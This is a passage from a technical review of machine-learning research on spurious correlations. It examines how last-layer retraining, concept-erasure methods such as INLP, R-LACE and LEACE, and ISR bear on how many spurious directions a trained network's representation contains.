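| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

The group that started out worst gained 21 points, but benign lesions without a patch lost 17. Averaged over the two classes, accuracy on images without a patch rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, so on these images the new head mostly exchanged missed cancers for false alarms. (In the same study, the corresponding average for birds on land rose from 86.2% to 94.1%.)

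The two malignant rows also cast doubt on the test. If the first network had associated patches with benign lesions, pasting them onto malignant ones should have lowered its accuracy, but it did not. After retraining, pasted patches made the head more likely to classify a lesion as malignant. Perhaps the pasted patches look different from real ones, in which case the balanced set contained a new shortcut.

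DFR can also have little to fix. Izmailov and colleagues tried it on chest X-rays labeled for collapsed lung, where many of the positive images show a drain inserted as treatment. Retraining often failed to improve on the original last layer, and they suggest that the network already weighted its features correctly.

### Why retraining works

The original explanation was that ERM learns good features but weights them badly. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) later tested how much group balance retraining needs. They balanced the held-out data only by class, which requires no group labels. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without any balancing. It matched DFR on Waterbirds but reached only 73.7% on CelebA, against DFR's 87.0%.

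They also reported a "free lunch" from splitting the training data in two, training the network on one part and refitting its last layer on the other. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over class-balanced ERM on all the data, which was puzzling because both parts had the same group imbalance.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that retraining works by counteracting neural collapse, in which the representations of all the training examples in a class converge on the class average. Majority groups would dominate that average and bias the last layer. A new last layer fitted to fresh data, whose representations had not collapsed, might then separate the classes with a wider margin. The evidence went against this explanation, because the representations did not collapse even after more than three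 times the usual amount of training, and a group's margin was a poor predictor of accuracy on that group.

Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the data used to train the network and the data used to retrain its last layer, while holding the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains over ERM only when its data was more balanced than the network's, and it hurt performance when its data was less balanced. A network with its last layer retrained at a given ratio scored much like a whole network trained at that ratio, and the correlation between the two scores was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

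The way the data were balanced explains most of the gain that LaBonte and colleagues got from refitting the last layer. On CelebA and CivilComments, they had balanced the classes during ERM by sampling the rarer class more often. Hill and colleagues point to a 2024 study by LaBonte and others which found that this can badly damage worst-group accuracy on those two datasets. Refitting the last layer therefore recovered accuracy lost to the oversampling. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so balancing the classes also balanced the groups.

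Even without better-balanced data, whitening the representation before fitting the head can improve worst-group accuracy. Whitening gives all the representation's principal directions the same variance, so the fit no longer favors high-variance ones. When Holstege and colleagues tried this without group labels, it added 13.5 points to worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Adding whitening to DFR helped only on Waterbirds.

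Of all the retraining results, this one comes closest to supporting a small spurious subspace. Holstege and colleagues measured how far a head $w$ leans on high-variance directions with

$$\frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w}{w^\top w},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representation. The ERM head scored high and the whitened head much lower. Since a minority of directions carries most of the variance, the gain on Waterbirds fits the idea that the background sits in a few leading directions. But the score describes the head as a whole and cannot separate background from bird, or count the directions behind either. Whitening would also make any spurious feature in a low-variance direction cheaper to use. The MultiNLI result may be a case where the spurious feature is not among the leading directions, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words are perhaps not a "simple" feature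 in this sense.

The choice of layer is also in dispute. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) challenges the assumption that the input to the last layer holds all the useful information. Earlier layers were often far more useful on new kinds of data. Classifiers trained on those layers without any examples from the new distribution often did about as well as last-layer retraining with such examples. A count of spurious directions at the last layer may therefore not apply to the best layer to use.

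As of late 2026, results on the standard benchmarks still support the basic finding that ERM networks, usually pretrained ones, represent the core features well enough for a linear head to use them. Most of the gain from retraining the head comes from the balance of the data used to fit it.

### One spurious attribute or a thousand

Balanced data tell the head which attribute to ignore, and they do so regardless of how many directions it has to ignore. Suppose that a representation has one core coordinate $z$, with mean $y$ and variance 1, and $m$ spurious attributes $a_1, \dots, a_m$, each equal to 1 or $-1$ and each with its own coordinate. Attribute $j$ agrees with the label with probability $p_j$, and given the label, all the coordinates are independent. If the two labels are equally common, the log-odds of the label are

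$$\log \frac{P(y = 1 \mid z, a)}{P(y = -1 \mid z, a)} = 2z + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \log \frac{p_j}{1 - p_j}.$$

This is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so logistic regression with enough data will find exactly these weights. With $p_j = 0.95$, as on Waterbirds, each attribute gets a weight of $\log 19 \approx 2.94$. On data balanced for every attribute, each $p_j$ is 0.5 and each attribute's weight is $\log 1 = 0$. The head then uses only $z$ and is right 84% of the time in every group. This accuracy is the same for $m = 1$ and $m = 1{,}000$, so we can't infer $m$ from the success of retraining.

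Now suppose there are three attributes and we balance the data for only the first. The first weight drops to zero, but the other two stay at 2.94. An example with label 1, $z = 1$ and $a_2 = a_3 = -1$ gets a score of $2 - 2.94 - 2.94 = -3.88$, so the head misclassifies it. If the test data also break only the first correlation, the head will be right about 98% of the time in all four groups formed by the label and the first attribute. Retraining would look completely successful on this benchmark, even though the head is right less than 3% of the time when both of the other attributes disagree with the label.

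Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) ran almost this experiment in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*. The top half of each image is a small photograph that determines the label. The bottom half has two independent spurious attributes: style (a digit or an item of clothing) and colour (red or green). Style agreed with the label 75% of the time, and they varied how often colour did. They balanced DFR's data for style alone, then measured worst-group accuracy over both attributes. When colour agreed with the label 95% of the time, this accuracy was 34.55% below that of DFR balanced for both.

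Ghaznavi and colleagues got better results without group labels by fitting the head to a mixture of the examples with the highest and lowest losses. High-loss examples tend to be ones where a shortcut fails, whether or not anyone has annotated that shortcut. On UrbanCars, which also has an unannotated spurious attribute, their method beat DFR by only 2.5 percentage points (82.1% to 79.6%).

A single background label can also cover many directions. If the particular lake or forest in each Waterbirds image was chosen without regard to the bird, then the colour of the water, the ripples, the shoreline and every other property of the background are unrelated to the bird label in the balanced data, so they don't help the head predict it. DFR's 92.9% is therefore compatible with a background that occupies two directions or two hundred.

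One objection is that real heads learn from limited data. In a sample of about 500 images, an attribute unrelated to the label typically has a correlation of about 0.04 with it by chance. That is harmless for one attribute, but a thousand strong ones could together outweigh the core feature. DFR's success therefore limits the total amount of spurious variation, but not the number of directions, because a thousand weak attributes may do less damage than ten strong ones, and the L1 penalty suppresses many of the weak ones.

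The number of attributes matters more for the work of balancing. Ten binary attributes and a binary label form 2,048 groups, and the Waterbirds validation set has only 1,199 images. Somebody also has to know what the attributes are. Invariance learning is meant for cases where nobody does, and there the differences between environments have to expose the spurious directions. DFR avoids that problem by starting from data in which the correlation is already broken. (Domain-adjusted regression, which Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski developed at about the same time as DFR, works from labelled environments instead.)

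### Zeros in the new head

The retrained last layers are often sparse, which might look like evidence of low dimension. Le and colleagues found that DFR set 65% of the weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on the skin images. If retraining works by switching off the spurious features, the number of zeros may indicate how many there are.

If the zeroed coordinates were the spurious ones, however, spurious features would occupy most of the representation, about 1,330 of 2,048 coordinates at 65% zeros and about 1,970 at 96%. The head uses the fewer remaining coordinates to recognize birds or tumours. Most of the zeros probably have nothing to do with spurious features, because an L1 penalty also removes coordinates that carry noise and tends to keep only some of the coordinates that carry the same information.

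The size of the held-out set accounts for much of the sparsity. A fit with an L1 penalty ordinarily has no more nonzero weights than there are examples. Le and colleagues had 240 held-out skin images, 60 in each of four groups, so at least 88% of the weights had to be zero whatever the network had learned. Averaging over ten balanced subsets doesn't change this, because the groups are already equal in size and each subset is therefore the whole set. On Waterbirds the ten subsets differ, and an averaged weight is normally zero only if all ten fits set it to zero. This may explain part of the gap between 65% and 96%.

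Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike the dimension of a subspace. A head with weights $(1, 0)$ uses one coordinate out of two. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees gives the same classifier weights of about $(0.71, 0.71)$, with no zeros. A single coordinate can also mix core and spurious information. Le and colleagues found neurons that responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when a patch was present, and DFR still used some of them. Methods that remove single neurons have the same problem.

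Retraining also doesn't need a sparse head to succeed. LaBonte and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which penalizes the squares of the weights and shrinks them without setting them to zero. Performance was similar with either penalty. They believe this is because L1 does not produce exact zeros under their training procedure, which updates the head in small steps. With the L2 penalty, their version of DFR reached 92.4% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, half a percentage point below the result of Kirichenko and colleagues.

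## How many directions must be removed before a spurious attribute can no longer be read?

Last-layer retraining leaves the spurious attribute in the representation and changes only how the head uses it. Erasure methods try to remove the attribute itself by removing directions from the representation. To remove gender from one language model's representations of biographies, researchers have used 300 directions, 100 directions and 1 direction. Removing one direction is always enough to hide a two-valued attribute from linear probes, in any representation, so the smallest figure doesn't support the claim that $d_s$ is small in trained networks.

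Most of the evidence concerns gender in text rather than backgrounds in photographs, and much of it comes from two datasets. The first is GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional word vectors. Researchers label a word "male" or "female" by its position along the direction from "she" to "he" and keep only the most extreme words, so this labeling method guarantees that gender is linearly readable. The second contains about 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labeled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. The language model BERT turns each biography into a 768-dimensional vector. The task is to predict the profession, and gender is the attribute to remove.

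### Removing whatever a classifier finds

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the representations.
2. Project all representations so that they have no component along the classifier's weights. This classifier is now useless.
3. Fit a new classifier to what is left, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the most common value.

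On GloVe, a linear classifier told male from female words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. On BERT representations of biographies, INLP used 300 classifiers, and accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The INLP paper concludes that gender is "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". If that were right, and other spurious attributes behaved like gender, a single attribute could push $d_s$ into the hundreds.

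INLP needs many rounds because a classifier usually reads an attribute along a different direction from the one in which the averages differ. Suppose a representation has two coordinates. Pictures with water average $(1, 1)$ and pictures with land average $(-1, -1)$. Within each kind, the coordinates are independent and Gaussian, with variance 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The best linear classifier weights the coordinates 4 to 1 because the first is less noisy, and it is right about 87% of the time. Projecting out $(4, 1)$ leaves the averages at about $(-0.18, 0.71)$ and $(0.18, -0.71)$, so a new classifier is still right about 65% of the time. Projecting out $(1, 1)$, the direction between the averages, moves both averages to zero and gives the two kinds the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart.

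With two coordinates, a second round of INLP would finish the job. With hundreds of coordinates, each round can leave another remainder.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point to a further problem with the support vector machine, the classifier that INLP often uses. Its direction depends mainly on examples near the class boundary and can fail to reflect where most examples lie. Their alternative, mean projection, removes the direction between the two class averages. On GloVe, one mean projection reduced a linear probe's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. With gender-neutral words as a third class, mean projection needed two directions to reduce accuracy to about 34%, and INLP took 12 rounds to reach 35%.

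The later rounds of INLP seem to remove very little gender information. INLP raised the word vectors' score on SimLex-999, which measures how well similarities between vectors correlate with human judgments, from 0.373 to 0.489. Its inventors suggested that the vectors contain a large gender component that human judgments do not reflect. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when the gender probe was already close to chance. One mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave almost the same correlation, 0.478 on average. Removing dozens of directions of any kind apparently raises the correlation, so the number of INLP rounds is a poor estimate of the number of gender directions.

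### Searching for the best subspace to remove

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) fix the number of directions in advance and search for the removal that most impairs linear probes. Their method, R-LACE, alternates between adjusting a linear classifier to lower its loss on the projected data and adjusting the projection to raise that loss. Projections of a given rank are hard to search directly, so R-LACE searches over weighted averages of them and rounds the result to a true projection at the end.

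On GloVe, removing one direction in this way brought the probe's accuracy to almost 50%, while INLP had not reached chance after removing 20. In Haghighatkhah and colleagues' experiments, INLP reached chance in 14 rounds, so the number it needs varies with the set-up. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues also compared the two methods on the BERT biographies, after reducing the representation to its 300 leading principal components. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

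| Removal | Directions removed | Gender probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

Removing one well-chosen direction brought the probe to chance, as removing INLP's hundred did, but lowered profession accuracy far less. Removing 100 directions with R-LACE also brought the probe to chance, so a successful removal gives only an upper limit on the number of directions needed.

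### Why one direction always suffices

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute. The result covers every loss that is convex in the probe's output, including the logistic loss used to fit most probes.

The first half of the proof shows that equal averages make linear probes useless. Let $\mu_i$ be the average representation of the examples with attribute value $i$, and let a probe output $Wx + b$. For a convex loss, the average loss over a set of points is at least the loss at their average point:

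$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(Wx + b,\, i) \mid \text{value } i\right] \ \ge\ \ell(W\mu_i + b,\, i).$$

If every $\mu_i$ equals the same vector $\mu$, the right-hand side is the loss of always outputting $W\mu + b$. Every probe therefore has a loss at least as high as that of some constant guess.

The second half shows that unequal averages always give some probe an advantage. Take an attribute with values 0 and 1, and let $p$ be the share of examples with value 1. The best constant guess gives value 1 the probability $p$. Starting from that guess, with all weights at zero, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is

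$$p\mu - p\mu_1 = -p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all examples. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ differ, this gradient is not zero, and giving the probe small weights along $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ lowers the loss.

Making the average representation the same for every value of an attribute is enough to erase the attribute linearly. An attribute with $k$ values has $k$ averages, and every difference between them is a linear combination of the $k - 1$ differences from the first. The differences therefore span at most $k - 1$ directions, for the same reason that $E$ environments expose at most $E - 1$. Projecting out that span makes the averages equal. For a two-valued attribute, the span is a single direction.

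It makes no difference how many coordinates carry the attribute. Suppose pictures with water have the average representation $(3, 5, 2, 1)$ and pictures with land $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, so that all four coordinates carry information about the background. The difference is $(2, 4, 2, 1)$, which has length 5, and the direction to remove is $u = (0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2)$. The positions of the two averages along $u$ are 6.2 and 1.2. Subtracting the projections gives

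$$(3, 5, 2, 1) - 6.2\,u = (0.52,\ 0.04,\ -0.48,\ -0.24),$$
$$(1, 1, 0, 0) - 1.2\,u = (0.52,\ 0.04,\ -0.48,\ -0.24).$$

The averages are now identical in every coordinate. The same subtraction would work with four million coordinates.

The guarantee is about loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative under AUC even when the averages are equal. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random example with the attribute above one without it. Suppose that after erasure, all land pictures lie at 0 on some coordinate, while three quarters of the water pictures lie at $-1$ and the rest at 3. Both averages are 0, so a probe fitted with the logistic loss gives the coordinate no weight. But ranking pictures from low to high on that coordinate puts a random water picture before a random land picture 75% of the time.

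### LEACE

Many linear maps make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least on average. For a two-valued attribute, with $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Belrose and colleagues' formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\ \delta.$$

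A least-squares classifier would read the attribute along the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. LEACE uses that reading to set how much it subtracts, but it subtracts along $\delta$, the direction between the averages. INLP with a least-squares classifier would project out $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ and leave part of the difference between the averages. In the earlier example with averages $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, LEACE subtracts $(4x_1 + x_2)/5$ times the vector $(1, 1)$, while mean projection subtracts $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ times the same vector. Both erase the attribute, but the average squared change is 3.6 for LEACE and 4.5 for mean projection.

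On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced a logistic-regression gender probe to chance by removing one direction. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how reliably the classifier recognized men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but restored some of the bias, widening the gap to 0.158.

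### What the counts depend on

The number of directions that LEACE removes depends on how many values the attribute has. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) makes this point about closed-form linear methods in general, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes it about LEACE and binary attributes. In a test by Belrose and colleagues with 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, LEACE lowered the rank of BERT's representations by 17, which is $18 - 1$. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered it by 360, which is $20 \times 18$, because the classifier has one weight vector per tag and each round projects out all of them. Even then, a probe could predict the tags better than chance. Both reductions follow from the number of tags and, for INLP, the number of rounds, so neither measures how BERT stores grammar.

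An experiment by Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues supports the same point without using a network. They shrank CelebA photographs to 50 by 50 greyscale pixels and applied R-LACE to the 2,500 raw pixel values. For each of six attributes, including glasses, smiles and hats, removing one direction brought a linear classifier to within one percentage point of guessing, but this does not imply that a photograph stores a smile in one dimension.

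Researchers still infer from such removals that a network represents an attribute in only a few dimensions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studies how five language models represent correctness. Removing one direction with R-LACE lowered a probe's AUC from 0.94 to 0.48 in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and to about 0.5 in the other four. The paper takes this as confirmation that the low-dimensional subspace it identified is necessary for detecting correctness. But correctness is a binary label there, so removing a single direction could have hidden it from a linear probe even if every coordinate carried it. After 32 rounds of INLP, AUCs were still 0.58 to 0.75. The paper interprets the diminishing effect of each round as a sign that the signal is concentrated in a few directions, but INLP can show the same pattern because it removes the wrong direction first.

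Researchers can learn about a network by erasing information from it and measuring how its behavior changes. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so the model's predictions clearly depend on these few directions. An older method based on orthogonal projection raised the loss to 3.24, so part of the effect depends on how the method changes the rest of the representation.

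### Erasing an attribute within each class, or in a new environment

Equal averages over the whole dataset can hide differences within each class. Suppose that, after erasure, female nurses average 1 on some coordinate and male nurses average $-1$, with the signs reversed for surgeons. If the four groups are equally large, the overall averages for women and men are both 0. A linear probe for gender fitted to everyone fails, but one fitted only to nurses can succeed. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) fitted separate probes within each task class and found that low leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage within classes.

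Erasing a two-valued attribute within each of $m$ classes takes up to $m$ directions, one for the difference between the attribute's two group averages in each class. The labels again set the limit, which is 28 for the 28 professions and two for the two bird types in Waterbirds. INLP's 300 rounds on the BERT biographies were aimed at this stricter goal of erasure within each class, since each round fitted its classifier to a single randomly chosen profession. Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead used 28 mean projections, one per profession. Profession accuracy was slightly higher than with INLP (75.2% against 74.7%), but INLP reduced the gap between men and women more (by 64% against 52%).

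A more serious limitation for invariance learning is that the averages depend on the dataset. Suppose the blueness and ripples of the background average $(2, 2)$ in water pictures and $(-2, -2)$ in land pictures. Projecting out the direction $(1, 1)$ makes both averages zero. If a new photographer's water pictures average $(3, 1)$ and land pictures average $(-3, -1)$, the same projection turns these averages into $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so a linear probe can read the background again. Removing one direction was enough to erase the label "water or land" from the first dataset, but the background still occupied two. Both directions count in the theorems about environments, because either could shift.

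### What remains after a direction is gone

The best-known warning about erasure, Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), predates all four methods. It examined word vectors from which other researchers had removed a "gender direction", the leading principal component of the differences between ten pairs of words such as "he" and "she". Gonen and Goldberg clustered the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups without using the labels, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. The clusters matched the original gender bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the removal. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

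A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words recovered the gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the gender direction was removed. Another method tries to concentrate gender in one coordinate while the word vectors are being trained, so that users can drop it. With that coordinate dropped, the same test still gave 96.5% accuracy.

The clustering result shows only that gender was still linearly readable after the chosen direction was removed, although people often cite these results as evidence that linear removal is superficial. The clustering method, k-means, assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the two clusters is flat. The chosen direction was therefore not the difference between the male and female averages of these words. If the earlier researchers had removed that difference, a linear probe would have failed. Ravfogel,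 Elazar and colleagues found the same weakness in directions that people choose by hand. Removing ten differences between gendered word pairs left a linear probe with 80.7% accuracy, while ten rounds of INLP left it with 54.4%.

A nonlinear probe would probably have succeeded anyway. A small neural network recovered gender from GloVe with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP and with 81.6% after one mean projection. After R-LACE removed one direction, a small neural network and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel both scored above 90%. Results also vary with the probe. After the same 35 rounds of INLP, a Gaussian-kernel classifier did no better than chance, so using that probe alone would have suggested that gender was gone.

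In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to extend linear erasure to nonlinear information. A kernel lets a linear method work on nonlinear features of the input, such as squares and products of its coordinates, without computing all of them. They mapped GloVe vectors into such a feature space, removed one direction there to erase gender, and trained a network to produce ordinary word vectors without that information. When the probe used the same kernel as the removal, its accuracy at predicting gender fell from above 99% to an average of 59% for polynomial kernels and 69% for Gaussian ones. But the removal was nearly useless against other probes. A small neural network still recovered gender with 97% accuracy, whichever kernel they had used.

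The $k - 1$ limit explains why this had little chance of working. In any feature space, removing one direction is enough to make the average features equal across the two values of a binary attribute, but this stops only probes that are linear in those features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) make this criticism of kernel erasure in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Belrose and colleagues go further and conjecture that no tractable method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

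If only linear readability matters, removing one direction per two-valued label is enough in every network, so the experiments cannot show whether a network has few spurious dimensions or many. Information about the attribute that can only be read nonlinearly may indeed not matter here, because the last layer of a classifier is linear, and so are the invariance methods that compare averages. If the average representations are equal for both values of the attribute, no linear head's average output can depend on it. The head can still make more errors for one value than for the other if the spread of its outputs differs.

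### What would show that the dimension is low

A convincing test would remove a small subspace and then show that newly trained nonlinear probes of several kinds also fail to recover the attribute, while the rest of the representation remains useful. A two-valued label does not guarantee this result, so observing this result would provide information about the network.

Saillenfest and Lemberger came closest to running this test. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that makes the distribution of representations, not just the average, as similar as possible across values of the attribute. Researchers choose how many dimensions to keep. In the stronger version, LEOPARD first removes the difference between the averages with an orthogonal form of LEACE. Saillenfest and Lemberger then trained neural networks to recover the attribute.

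| Data and attribute | Dimensions kept | Nonlinear probe before | Nonlinear probe after | Chance | Task accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, gender | 125 of 300 | 100% | 51.8% | 50% | – |
| BERT biographies, gender | 150 of 768 | 99.4% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 80.0%, 65.5% |
| BERT biographies, gender | 50 of 768 | 99.4% | 54.1% | 53.5% | 80.0%, 54.1% |
| Tweets, race | 15 | 88.0% | 57.2% | 50% | 75.8%, 70.2% |

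Bringing the nonlinear probe close to chance required removing 175 of GloVe's 300 dimensions and 618 of BERT's 768. Saillenfest and Lemberger write that removing even a few dimensions can make an attribute much harder to recover, but that strong erasure "often requires neutralizing a large subspace".

These figures are upper limits, since a better search might find a smaller subspace. The figure for the biographies is also too high because gender and profession are correlated. Knowing that someone is a nurse makes it easier to predict their gender, so hiding gender completely requires hiding part of the profession as well. This problem doesn't arise with the tweets, where the task is to tell happy ones from sad ones, because the dataset balances race, inferred from dialect, against sentiment. With only 15 dimensions left, the probe still predicted race 7 points above chance.

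Other recent methods also target nonlinear probes, but they do not remove a linear subspace, so their results do not show how many directions must be removed. Akbari and colleagues pass representations through a series of trained nonlinear encoders, each of which reduces the statistical dependence on the attribute a little further. They found that erasure reduced task accuracy less in more capable language models, whose representations separate the attribute from the task better. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder whose output should be independent of the attribute, and a decoder that must rebuild the original representation from that output and the attribute. On the BERT biographies, they report a better trade-off between hiding gender and keeping profession accuracy than competing methods, including that of Akbari and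 colleagues.

None of these 2025 and 2026 studies found that removing only a few directions makes nonlinear probes fail. They tested gender and race in text, so the result might differ for the background in Waterbirds.

Attributes with many values offer another test that needs only linear tools. If someone labelled 200 kinds of scenery behind the birds, the average representations for each kind could differ in up to 199 directions. If three directions carried nearly all of those differences, that would be evidence about how the network represents scenery, because 200 labels allow far more.

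## How many spurious directions do methods find when they compare environments?

In the main experiments that compare environments inside trained networks, researchers fixed the number of spurious directions in advance or tuned it as a hyperparameter. The results show that weakening even one direction can help a good deal, but they do not measure how many spurious directions a network has.

### ISR on trained networks

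Wang and colleagues applied ISR-Mean, which compares class averages across environments, and ISR-Cov, which compares covariances, to the representations of existing networks, ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT for MultiNLI. As in DFR, they kept the network fixed and replaced its last layer, but they fitted the new layer to the skewed training data instead of a balanced set. On Waterbirds, they also tried CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, without training its network further. The table gives worst-group accuracy with ERM.

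| Dataset | Network | Ordinary last layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | BERT | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| Waterbirds | CLIP | 53.0% | 71.8% | 55.8% |

The cost in average accuracy was small except on CelebA, where ISR-Cov lowered it from 95.1% to 90.1%.

The environments in these experiments are the two values of the spurious attribute, not separate sources of data such as hospitals. On Waterbirds, one environment holds all the pictures with water and the other all those with land. ISR-Mean takes the average representation of one kind of bird in each environment and treats the difference as spurious. This is almost the same calculation as mean projection, so with two environments ISR-Mean would find one direction in any network.

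Wang and colleagues state this limit in their appendix and give it as their reason for assuming $d_s = 1$ on all three datasets. *Invariant-feature Subspace Recovery (ISR)*, by Wang, Si and colleagues, also sets the number of directions to 1 in the usage example for its code.

The gains in accuracy do not confirm the assumption, because removing just one of fifty spurious directions can also raise accuracy. In a 2023 extension of the work, Wang and colleagues observed this kind of partial success on artificial data with a known $d_s$, which they varied from three to six. They gave ISR-Regression, a version for numerical targets, fewer environments than its theorem requires, and it still had a lower error than ERM and IRM. For such cases, they advise removing the directions that vary between the environments and accepting that others remain.

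ISR-Cov has no such ceiling, since the difference between two covariance matrices can have high rank. For this method, Wang and colleagues write that they did not know the true $d_s$ of the learned features, so they tuned it as a hyperparameter. The paper does not give the values they chose. A tuned $d_s$ need not equal the number of spurious directions, because it is the number of directions whose removal worked best with a particular classifier and amount of noise.

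### Does the gap between the two methods point to more directions?

On the ERM networks, ISR-Cov beat ISR-Mean by 6 points on Waterbirds and by 24 on CelebA. (On MultiNLI the gap was under 2 points, less than the standard deviation of ISR-Cov's result across random seeds.) The obvious explanation is that background and gender each occupy more than the one direction ISR-Mean can find. This could happen because ISR-Mean equalizes the averages for only one class, so if water shifts the representation of a gull differently from that of a sparrow, a second direction remains.

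Several other explanations fit the same numbers. The simplest is that ISR-Cov also needed only one direction but found a better one. The two methods look for different things, and an example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that the representation of a waterbird picture has three background coordinates:

| Coordinate | Average on water, on land | Variance on water, on land |
|---|---|---|
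| Blueness | 2, −2 | 1, 1 |
| Ripples | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Foliage | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The difference between the averages is $(4, 0, 0)$, so ISR-Mean removes blueness. The difference between the covariances has diagonal entries 0, 3 and −2, so ISR-Cov removes ripples with $d_s = 1$ and both ripples and foliage with $d_s = 2$. Neither setting removes blueness, the only coordinate here that helps a linear classifier tell water from land. ISR-Cov may have missed a spurious direction in a similar way with CLIP, where it gained only 3 points and ISR-Mean gained 19. If the covariance difference reliably revealed the whole spurious subspace, as it does in the theoretical model, ISR-Cov should have done at least as well as ISR-Mean on every network.

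The gap between ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov also nearly disappears when the original training already corrects for group sizes. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on all three datasets with networks trained by group DRO and by reweighting, which makes rare groups count for more in the loss. ISR-Mean did better in four of the six comparisons, and the two methods never differed by more than 1.6 points. On CelebA, ISR-Mean raised the reweighted network from 84.4% to 90.1%, well above anything ISR-Cov achieved on the ERM network. These networks depended less on the spurious attribute to begin with, so there was less to fix. Even so, anyone claiming that CelebA has a certain number of gender directions would have to specify the network.

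Wang and colleagues' implementation also shrinks the representation along these directions, rather than removing them, before fitting the classifier, to avoid numerical instability. They call this equivalent to removing them, but a classifier with no penalty on its weights could undo any shrinking short of zero by using a larger weight. By the max-margin formula of Holstege and colleagues, shrinking a direction to a fifth of its former scale makes the penalty for using it 25 times as large. The result therefore depends on how much they shrank each direction as well as on how many they shrank.

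ISR-Cov may therefore work partly as whitening does. Covariances tend to differ most where the variance is large, so shrinking the top directions of the difference would make the classifier rely less on high-variance features, spurious or not. In Holstege and colleagues' experiments, whitening alone helped on Waterbirds about as much as ISR-Mean did here. But whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where both ISR methods helped, so a whitening effect can't fully explain ISR-Cov's gains.

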